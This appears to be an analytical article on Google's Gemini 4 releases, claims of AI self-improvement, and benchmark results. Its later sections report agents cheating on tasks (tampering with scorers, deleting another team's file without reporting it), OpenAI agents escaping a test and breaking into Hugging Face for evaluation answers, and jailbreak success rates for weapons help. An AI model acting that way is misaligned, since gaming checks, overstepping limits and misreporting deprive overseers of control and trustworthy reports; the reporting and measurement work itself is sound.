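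The wait for a new small model, by contrast, got longer. Hydrogen seems to be the next Flash under another name, since it has the same price as Gemini 3.6 Flash and Google wrote instructions for moving to it from Gemini 3.8 Flash. It took more than three times as long to arrive as the previous Flash update. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because Hydrogen belongs to a new generation and Gemini 3.8 Flash was an update within an old one. Google had not entirely retired Gemini 3.8 Flash, which in late November was still the default in CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing security flaws.

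### One model improved, or several models?

In September, Kavukcuoglu spoke of an early version of Gemini 4 and rapid updates to it. It is hard to check from the models' names whether that happened. The Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements instead of numbered by version, and the names don't indicate the order of release or which model replaces which.

On 1 December, Google announced that from 15 December developers would no longer be able to select Argon in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and that any program still requesting Argon would automatically get Carbon. The two models have the same prices and limits and accept requests in the same format. Carbon is therefore an update to Argon in practice, whatever Google calls it, though this doesn't prove that Google made it by continuing Argon's training.

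Hydrogen and Neon are different products from Argon. A customer who needs Argon's full ability can't treat Hydrogen as its next version. So one of the three releases after Argon closely fits the September description, and the other two added new products to the family.

The replacement also showed a drawback of updating quickly. Carbon can use more thinking tokens than Argon, which makes some answers slower and more expensive even though the price per token is the same. Google advised developers to check their settings before the change, but they had two weeks to do so, which is a short time for a company that has built a product on Argon.

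### The interview of 29 November

Kavukcuoglu explained the run of releases in an interview with the Financial Times. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) summarizes him as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities. The Financial Times headline, listed in Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026), was stronger: "Google DeepMind chief says recent leap in AI capabilities is from self-improvement".

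The interview doesn't make clear whether Kavukcuoglu meant that the technique was a major factor or the whole cause. It doesn't directly quote him using the words "recursive self-improvement", and it gives no figure for how much the technique helped, as Faisal pointed out. Some widely shared posts went much further and claimed that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. Faisal reports that someone checked eight such claims against the interview and found support for only three.

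Kavukcuoglu also used the interview to answer the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had written in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its chance of returning to the front had fallen to zero. He said members of the Gemini team had stuck the report on their desks as motivation and now wanted SemiAnalysis to take it back. He called staying at the frontier "priority zero". He also said Neon had brought record daily use of Antigravity and the Gemini app, but Google gave no user numbers.

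He had another reason to talk about self-improvement. Alphabet's spending on computing had worried investors so much that its market value fell by about half a trillion dollars in one day in October. If AI can use that computing power to build better AI, the spending is easier to defend. That incentive is a reason to want figures to support his account, though it doesn't make the account false.

Kavukcuoglu said Google would never completely give up human oversight of the process, because it was wary of losing control of a superintelligence. Google could keep this commitment by having people choose every experiment or by having them only approve the finished model, so it could greatly reduce its supervision without breaking it.

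Ten days earlier, he had been more specific on DeepMind's podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry, in an episode that moon.fm lists as "Gemini and the path to AGI with Koray Kavukcuoglu". He said that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents decide which experiments to run, manage the budget and do the work, while people can still read their reasoning. Google's experiment on the chain of thought had shown that such reasoning can leave out cheating, so people supervising these agents would also need to check their results.

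### What recursive self-improvement covers

At present the term mostly refers to AI doing parts of the ordinary work of model development:

- **Writing code.** An agent writes the programs that train and test a model.
- **Proposing designs.** It suggests a change to the model's structure or to the training method, then tries the change on a small model.
- **Tuning settings.** It runs many short experiments to find out, for example, how strongly each training step should adjust the model.
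- **Making training data.** An existing model writes problems, solutions or example answers for a new one.
- **Finding faults.** An agent reads the records of a failed training run and looks for the bug.

The process is recursive because Gemini 4 helps researchers build a better model, which then helps them build the next one. Progress speeds up if each model also shortens the next round of work. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, better tools may only keep progress going at the same rate.

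Kavukcuoglu described a full loop in which AI would look for new data, model structures and algorithms, form hypotheses, run experiments, and then train and select candidates for the next model without people. He acknowledged on the podcast that Google is still far from this. In May, Hassabis had used the milder phrase "soft self-improvement" for coding agents that make engineers much more productive, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). That phrase still seems to describe most of what Google is doing, though agents now also run some experiments themselves.

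A loose definition can make the claim almost impossible to dispute. Distilling a large model into a small one counts as AI helping to make AI, but researchers were doing that years before Gemini. Pichai said in October that Google was good at distillation. If Google made Hydrogen and Neon this way, AI helped to produce them. That would explain why they are cheap for their ability, but not why Google's most capable models improved.

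Fry suggested that agents are fairly good at climbing a hill they are already on, but asked whether they can find a higher one. Her example was the change from recurrent neural networks, which process text one step at a time, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Kavukcuoglu thought AI could make a discovery of that kind, but said he had not yet seen it happen. He also said that even if Google could one day press a button to make Gemini 13 or 14, people would still have to decide what they wanted the model to do.

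### AlphaEvolve, a measured example

The best-documented case of Gemini improving Gemini is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google presented in May 2025. An engineer gives it a working program and an automatic way to score new versions. Gemini proposes changes, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then builds on the best ones. It can repeat this cycle far more often than a person could.

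Google used it to make a matrix multiplication routine in Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. These figures suggest the routine had taken up roughly 4% to 5% of training time.

If the routine runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it takes 1 / 1.23 = 0.813 of its old time, or 18.7% less. For that to cut total training time by 1%, the routine must have taken up 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5.3%, of the total. If Google instead meant that the routine took 23% less time, its share was 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3%. Both figures are close to 5%, which is believable for one routine among many.

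In a 100-day training run, the time spent on the routine would have fallen from about 5.3 days to 4.3, saving Google one day. Even if AlphaEvolve had cut the routine's time to zero, the saving would have been only 5.3 days. To halve the training time, Google would need 69 improvements, each taking 1% off the time left after the previous one.

A saving of one per cent is still worthwhile when a company spends billions of dollars developing models. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. Google said that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise such a routine from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. This may speed up research more than the shorter training run does, since the experts could spend those weeks on something else.

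AlphaEvolve is good evidence that recursive self-improvement is real. Gemini found a change that cut the training time of later Gemini models by 1%, as measured by Google. But a saving that small can't explain why Google replaced Argon after four weeks when it had needed about 13 to replace Gemini 3 Pro. The method also needs a way to score results automatically, which is easy for the speed of a routine but much harder for the choice of a research direction. The agents of 2026 are much more capable than AlphaEvolve was in 2025, so their contribution is probably larger, but Google has not given comparable figures for them.

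### What the 2026 figures measure

AI produces more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's summary of the Argon safety report. AI did most of the work in about 44% of code changes in April and 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, so engineers seem to have delegated much less of the judgement than of the code writing.

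Anthropic similarly reported that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's internal codebase. These percentages don't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part four times as fast. The coding then takes 10% of a week, and all the work takes 70% of a week. The researcher is about 1.4 times as productive, even if AI writes every line.

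By Google's figures, AI's share of the coding doubled from April to September. That period includes the months when Google was discarding candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The heavier use of AI may well have helped Gemini 4 succeed, but it was clearly not enough by itself to produce a good model, since Gemini 3.5 Pro failed.

OpenAI has published a more useful measure than lines of code because it counts finished work. In an internal study, it estimated how often agents could complete research and development tasks that take a person two to four hours. Their success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to DeepTech深科技. That is quick progress, but the agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of a few hours, and a new model takes many months. The figures show what was possible in 2026, but they don't show what happened at Google, because OpenAI is a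 rival with different models and methods.

When Google assessed Argon under its Frontier Safety Framework, it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. A few weeks later, Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much of the credit for a faster schedule. Google's finding is the hardest evidence to reconcile with his claim, but both could be right. The framework's critical level requires AI progress to be substantially faster than in the past, and a tool can help a great deal without having that effect. The agents may also have become more useful after the assessment. But if self-improvement had transformed the speed of research by November, Google would have to consider whether its AI had reached a level for which it recommends much stronger security.

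### Other explanations for the pace

Several other causes could have produced the same run of releases, and some of them come from Kavukcuoglu himself.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI sped up the research | Agents run some experiments, and AI writes most of the code | How much improvement agents and people each get from the same amount of computing power |
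| The models share one pre-trained base | Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro | Which base model each of the four came from |
| Teams worked in parallel | Kavukcuoglu described this on the podcast | When work on each model began and ended |
| Google had more computing power | Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion this year | How much each model used, and how long teams waited for it |
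| Google was releasing a backlog | Hydrogen followed Carbon after two days | When Google saved the checkpoint it released |

Parallel work best explains the cluster in November. Kavukcuoglu told Fry that while one team is finishing the current Gemini, others are already working on the next two. Each generation has at least a year of research behind it, and Google may release six models in that time. If every model took 12 months to develop, a single team would release one a year, while six teams starting two months apart would release one every two months without developing any model faster. Self-improvement should shorten the development time itself, so knowing when work on each model started would help show whether it played a part.

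The timing of the main decisions also suggests that researchers made them, though agents may have helped to carry them out. Kavukcuoglu said the team had settled on its research directions six or seven months before the podcast, which means April or May. At that time AI was doing most of the work in fewer than half of DeepMind's code changes, and Hassabis was still talking about more productive engineers.

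A shared base would help explain why the models could come out so close together, because Google would have needed only one pre-training run. Google has not confirmed that all four models came from the same run, and they may not have, since Kavukcuoglu said that Google's model design had changed in the previous six months.

The effect of extra computing power is harder to judge. Google said in July that it was still short of chips, and much of this year's spending will pay for data centres that open later. But sharing the existing chips better could have helped. Kavukcuoglu's second job as Google's chief AI architect puts him in a good position to settle disputes over chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026). The same article cautions against directly crediting the August reorganisation for the releases.

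Part of the apparent leap probably also came from Google releasing abilities its internal models already had. Kavukcuoglu said that these models had been far ahead of Google's public ones before Argon, and that the gap narrowed as the new models came out.

Carbon may have followed Argon so quickly because Argon was released early, rather than because Google was working faster. Argon came out after only a few weeks of post-training, when there was still a lot to improve. If Google had waited until November and released only Carbon, customers would have got it on the same day, but it would not have counted as a 28-day update.

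These causes also affect each other. Agents that can run experiments on their own make extra chips more useful, and extra chips let Google run more agents. That makes it hard to divide the credit precisely, even for someone with all of Google's records. Google could still run a useful test by giving agents and researchers the same amount of computing power and comparing what they find. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) noted that Google has not disclosed what share of its computing power agents control or how much of the recent improvement came from automated research.

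The pace of releases over the next few months will provide some evidence. It should slow down if Google was mainly clearing a backlog, but if its research has really sped up, the next generation should also arrive sooner. On 2 December Google added Gemini 4 Live, for spoken conversation, and Gemini 4 Live Translate, for interpreting speech. By 3 December it had not updated Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon, but the oldest had been out for only 23 days.

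## How well the Gemini 4 models perform

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Scores published that day by the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) showed that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's best public model and slightly behind two of Anthropic's. Kavukcuoglu had called the early results exciting a week before, so these scores are about as close to those results as an outsider can get. Argon was behind in some kinds of programming, and OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models in November. Neon, the last of the four Gemini 4 models, cheats on tasks far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

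### What people inside Google said

Bloomberg reported on 30 September that some Google employees had doubts about Gemini 4. The report seems to have come out just before Google's announcement, because Alphabet's shares gave up their gains in response to the report late in the regular trading day, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026). The people Bloomberg interviewed had therefore formed their opinions on pre-release versions.

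They said Gemini 4 did well on the usual benchmarks but less well on employees' real work, and struggled with some programming tasks. *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* (鲍, 2026) gives a fuller account of the report. One person found the model weak at front-end design, which covers how an app or website looks and responds to its user. Two people familiar with the model thought it suffered from "benchmaxxing", an industry word for putting test scores ahead of making a useful product.

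Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, told Bloomberg that quoting such scores is like a parent boasting about a child's SAT results, which don't translate into real-world performance. Surge AI sells training data and evaluations produced by people, so Chen has a commercial reason to distrust automatic tests. But Kilpatrick, who works at Google, had also warned in May about teams that optimise for benchmarks.

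One of Bloomberg's sources praised the model's work with video, such as extracting information about a clip, and thought it competitive in safety and cybersecurity. Some employees expected Gemini 4 to trail Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra in certain areas even at its best, while others thought the version about to come out had caught up. An employee familiar with the model's development said most people at Google agreed that it was at the frontier, and denied that it did badly on messy, real-world programming tasks.

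Google told Bloomberg that the claims about coding were inaccurate, and cited Kavukcuoglu's remarks at The Information's conference a week earlier. That is a weak answer, because the sceptical employees were disputing Kavukcuoglu's confidence.

Tulsee Doshi's statement that many employees relied on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems is a little more useful, because it describes what people did. It would be better evidence if those employees chose Argon when they could just as easily have used Fable or Astra, but Doshi did not say whether they had that choice. Doshi also told Mills that Argon had "frontier capabilities across several domains", so it may not have had them in others.

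This testimony doesn't establish how good the model was. The complaints are good evidence that Argon failed at some real tasks, but they are a poor guide to how often it failed. If 2,000 engineers had tried it and 3% were disappointed, a reporter could still have found 60 unhappy people. Doshi's "many" and Bloomberg's "some" can both be true. Doshi and Bloomberg may also have been describing different checkpoints, since Google was still training the model in September.

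### Google's own scores for Argon

Google published a table of 19 benchmark results when it opened Argon to the public on 13 October. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) counts 13 outright wins for Argon, one tie for first and five losses. Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026) counts 14 wins, presumably including the tie. The agreement is reassuring because The Stochastic Parrot is an automated site that uses an Anthropic model as its judge.

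智东西's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026) lists the results Google stressed at the announcement. The rival models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, all already released.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Argon's place among these models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | First |
| Vals Index | Professional work in finance, programming, law and tax | First |
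| AutomationBench | Carrying out business processes from start to finish | First |
| LVBench | Understanding long videos | First |
| CWE-bench v1 | Repairing security flaws | Tied with GPT-6 Astra at 68% |

According to 凤凰网's summary of Bloomberg's report, Google's model beat Astra on a security test. The two models tied on CWE-bench, so Google may have meant another test. It also has an internal benchmark for finding security flaws in code in 20 programming languages.

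Argon's clearest loss was in coding. It came first on DeepSWE, but according to Actu Alt Plus, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average across the coding tests. How good a model looks at coding therefore depends heavily on which result the company advertises.

Google's chart left out Claude Sonnet 5.5. Argon would still have led the Vals Index, where it scored 68.90 and Sonnet 5.5 came second with 67.04. On other tests, though, Sonnet 5.5 was the strongest competitor, which readers couldn't tell from Google's chart.

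Google ran ten of the 19 Argon tests itself. Other developers do the same, and it isn't improper, but a company knows how to get the best results from its own model and has less reason to put the same effort into a rival's. The Vals Index is a better guide because an outside organisation runs it.

Google's launch material also included a score from Text Arena, where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Argon scored 1,525 at a combined price of $8 per million tokens. That price matches Google's standard rates of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens if customers send three input tokens for every output token, so the comparison did not depend on the introductory discount. A good Text Arena score shows that people like a model's answers, which is useful for a chatbot, but it is little evidence of whether a 50-step programming job will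 work at the end.

### How a benchmark ranking can change

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without cheating by training it on similar tasks. If a benchmark asks the model to fix a known fault in a program and checks the fix with hidden tests, the developer can create thousands of similar exercises and use them for reinforcement learning. The model gets better at that kind of exercise, but whether it also gets better at a programmer's ordinary work depends on how similar that work is to the exercises.

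Suppose 30% of a company's programming tasks resemble the benchmark. Model A solves 80% of those and 50% of the others, while model B solves 70% and 60%. Model A scores ten points higher on the benchmark, but model B solves more of the company's tasks overall, 63% compared with 59%.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could explain the complaint about front-end design. A program can check whether code passes its tests more easily than whether a web page looks good, so this training would improve a model's bug fixing more than its design sense. The usual coding benchmarks would mostly measure the bug fixing. Bloomberg's sources described this pattern, but Google has not published anything that confirms the cause.

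The tools a model works with also affect its score. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* gives results from before Gemini 4 for a set of 30 app-programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 28.0% of them using OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 8.0% using Google's Antigravity kit. Each model used its own maker's tool, so the scores measure the model and tool together. If Codex is better than Antigravity at showing a model its error messages, some of the 20-point gap is due to the tools.

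In the same results, Astra passed three and a half times as many tasks as Gemini 3.8 Flash but cost nearly 11 times as much, an average of $375.70 compared with $34.50. Astra completed 82.2% of the work on average but passed only 28.0% of the tasks, because a task counts as passed only if everything works.

Giving a model more compute can reverse a ranking. With one attempt each, a model that solves a problem 40% of the time ranks below one that solves it 60% of the time. But if the weaker model gets three independent attempts and any success counts, its success rate rises to about 78%. Longer reasoning has a similar effect, although the gains are harder to predict.

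ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to figure out without instructions, shows how much the setup can include. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% at a cost of $19,000. For that run, an adapter kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so Astra could build on its earlier work. A model without such help might have to work out a game's rules repeatedly. A fair comparison between Astra and any Gemini 4 model on this test would need a similar adapter and budget for both.

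### Artificial Analysis' results for Argon

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model it covers, which removes some of these problems. According to its page on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, the version of its Intelligence Index used for Argon combines ten tests, including tests of scientific programming, office work, factual knowledge and the use of long documents.

On 30 September, Argon scored 53 on the index, level with GPT-6 Astra and one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. 智东西 reported that Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 53 and that only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher. Artificial Analysis ranked Argon eighth of 223 on its own page, probably because it counts the same model at different reasoning settings separately.

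Argon scored much higher than Google's older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest Flash model, scored 41. Argon beat the latter by 12 points, so it clearly met the standard that the candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro had failed to meet.

| Measure, 30 September 2026 | Argon | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | GPT-6 Astra 53, GPT-6.1 Sol 52 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business processes) | 78% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 71% |
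| Terminal-Bench 4 (work at a computer's command line) | 57% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 64%, Claude Opus 5.5 60%, GPT-6 Astra 59% |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 50% | GPT-6 Astra 63% |
| Output tokens per task | 62,000 | GPT-6 Astra 27,000 |
| Cost per task at the introductory price | $1.99 | GPT-6 Astra $3.26 |

Agents had been a weak area for Gemini, but an outside tester ranked Argon first on AutomationBench-AA, seven points ahead of the next model. This result is especially convincing because Google had also ranked Argon first on AutomationBench.

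Gemini 4 compared less well with its rivals on Terminal-Bench 4, in which an agent carries out programming and system tasks by typing commands. Its score of 57% was a huge improvement on Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4% or so, but three rival models scored higher. The two-point gap to Astra may be due to chance. On a test with 100 tasks, for instance, a score near 57% would have a standard error of about five points. The seven-point gap to Sonnet 5.5 is more likely to be real, and it is consistent with Opus 5.5's higher coding average in Google's own table.

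Artificial Analysis also tested office work on AA-Briefcase, which uses checklists as well as ratings for analysis and presentation. Argon met 65% of the checklist requirements, more than any model the company had tested before. Its presentation rating was 1,308, compared with 1,494 overall. This resembles the complaint about front-end design, because in both cases the model apparently did what the task required but was weaker at making the result look good. Reports and websites differ, though, so the similarity only hints at a general weakness.

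These tests were independent, but they still depended on Google. Ordinary customers could not use Argon on 30 September, so Artificial Analysis must have had early access. It also used a new Google feature that prevents timeouts by pausing a very long answer and resuming it in another request. It tested Argon two weeks before the public release, while Google was still adjusting the guardrails. Stricter guardrails could slightly lower a score if they make the model refuse a legitimate task, particularly in cybersecurity.

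### What Argon's results cost

Artificial Analysis found that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's index score at 60% of the cost per task. The saving came entirely from Argon's lower price per token, since it generated 2.3 times as many tokens. If both models generate tokens at the same speed, a task that takes Astra five minutes would take Argon more than 11.

The advantage was also temporary, because at full price Argon costs $3.98 per task, 22% more than GPT-6 Astra cost in September. Even at half price, Argon cost more than GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point less and cost about 74 cents per task.

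One of Bloomberg's sources said Gemini 4 is a very large model, and such models are usually expensive to run. If the source is right, the introductory price may have been partly a subsidy to win back programmers. Google's costs are not public, so we can't tell whether it made money on Argon at $2 and $10.

### Knowledge and guessing

Argon's most unusual result was on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers and allows "I don't know" as an answer. Artificial Analysis calculated Argon's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, as 15%, against 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Argon's rate was the lowest of any model that scored at least 45 on the Intelligence Index.

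The rate is easy to misread, because 15% is not the share of all answers that were wrong. For 1,000 questions, the published percentages work out roughly like this:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 |

Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives a net score per 100 questions of about 42 for Argon and 44 for Astra. Artificial Analysis published 42 and 43, and the difference comes from rounding in the percentages.

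The two models reached almost the same score, but Astra gives 130 more correct answers and 114 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.14 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A lawyer looking up cases would probably want Argon, since one invented case can ruin a filing. Someone who wants ideas for a quiz and checks every answer would do better with Astra.

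Argon, the newer flagship, answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 55% right. Argon may have scored lower because it guesses less. A model that answers every question gets some right by luck, and it loses those points when it is trained to leave questions unanswered. Google may also have had less time to work on factual questions in a few weeks of post-training. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

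This kind of caution is also valuable in an agent, but AA-Omniscience only tests how a model responds to questions, and an agent that is honest about facts can still cut corners on a job.

### How often Gemini agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

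*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of program files did well by the simplest measure, the amount of free space, but it did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. It then finished without filing a report.

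The final score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives most of the figures below. Neon's figure comes from Gray Swan.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
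| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least often, so Neon ranked eighth at best. Neon cheated about twice as often as Fable 5.2 and ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in most of its runs. Flash had been Google's most capable model until the end of September.

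Some of these gaps are more reliable than others. Five runs of each of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs per model, and if they were equally weighted, each would count for 0.8 percentage points. The real number of runs must be higher, because 4.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, but 125 is a useful minimum. With 125 independent runs, the gap of 3.9 points between Neon and Fable 5.2 would have a standard error of about three points, so it could easily be luck. The gap of almost 55 points between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be luck.

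The average also doesn't show how a model's cheating is distributed. Always cheating in one scenario adds four percentage points to a model's score. Neon could have reached 8.0% by always cheating in two scenarios and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. A customer could avoid two known situations fairly easily, but would have to check all of the model's work if it cheated occasionally everywhere.

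The fall from 62.8% to 8.0% shows that Google can now make a model that seldom cheats. But it compares Gemini 3.8 Flash with Neon, a more expensive model, so it doesn't measure the progress Google made in one update. Hydrogen replaced Flash, and these figures don't show how a customer who switched to it fared.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which protects the benchmark from the problem Bloomberg's sources described. The scenarios probably overstate how often the same models cheat in everyday use, since a test for cheating has to offer opportunities to cheat. But a low rate doesn't guarantee that a company's models won't cheat. OpenAI, which had the best score in December, had one of the year's most serious cases of cheating in July. According to InternetUA, a group of its agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging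 Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has released newer models since then.

Gray Swan argued that a model that cheats when little is at stake is likely to be a bigger problem when the stakes are higher (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Google evidently considers the risk worth checking, because its safety report on Argon has a section on cheating and overreach.

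Cheating also makes benchmark scores less trustworthy. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on hacking tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, which dropped to 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. A model like Gemini 3.8 Flash may look more capable than it is on a test that is easy to cheat on. If Google's newer models cheat less, the real improvement from Flash to Gemini 4 could be larger than such tests show.

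Gray Swan also tested Neon's safeguards. A single attempt to trick the model into helping with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, Neon's figure was 6.2%. Over 12 independent attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the chance of at least one success would be about 51% with Neon and 16% with Astra.

### Where Google caught up

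The evidence that Google caught up is strongest for office and business work. Argon came first on the Vals Index and on both versions of the automation test, and outsiders ran at least two of these three comparisons. Its overall tie with GPT-6 Astra is also solid, since Artificial Analysis tested both models the same way. These scores support Kavukcuoglu's description of the early results as strong, at least by September's standards.

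The coding results are mixed. Google reported Argon first on DeepSWE, but Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth on Terminal-Bench 4, and Opus 5.5 had the better average in Google's own table. The anonymous employees' complaints are more consistent with the less favorable results. Argon seems to have gone from far behind to slightly behind, with front-end design a particular weakness.

Google still trailed in how many factual questions its models answered correctly, but it was well ahead in how rarely they made things up. Neon was close to Anthropic's models on cheating and clearly worse than OpenAI's.

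When Argon opened to the public on 13 October, its main rival was GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, 35 days later, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out that month too. A customer in December therefore can't tell which model is best from a tie with September's models. Google had also replaced Argon with Carbon by then, so a fair comparison for December would run Carbon and the two November models on the same tests with the same budget.
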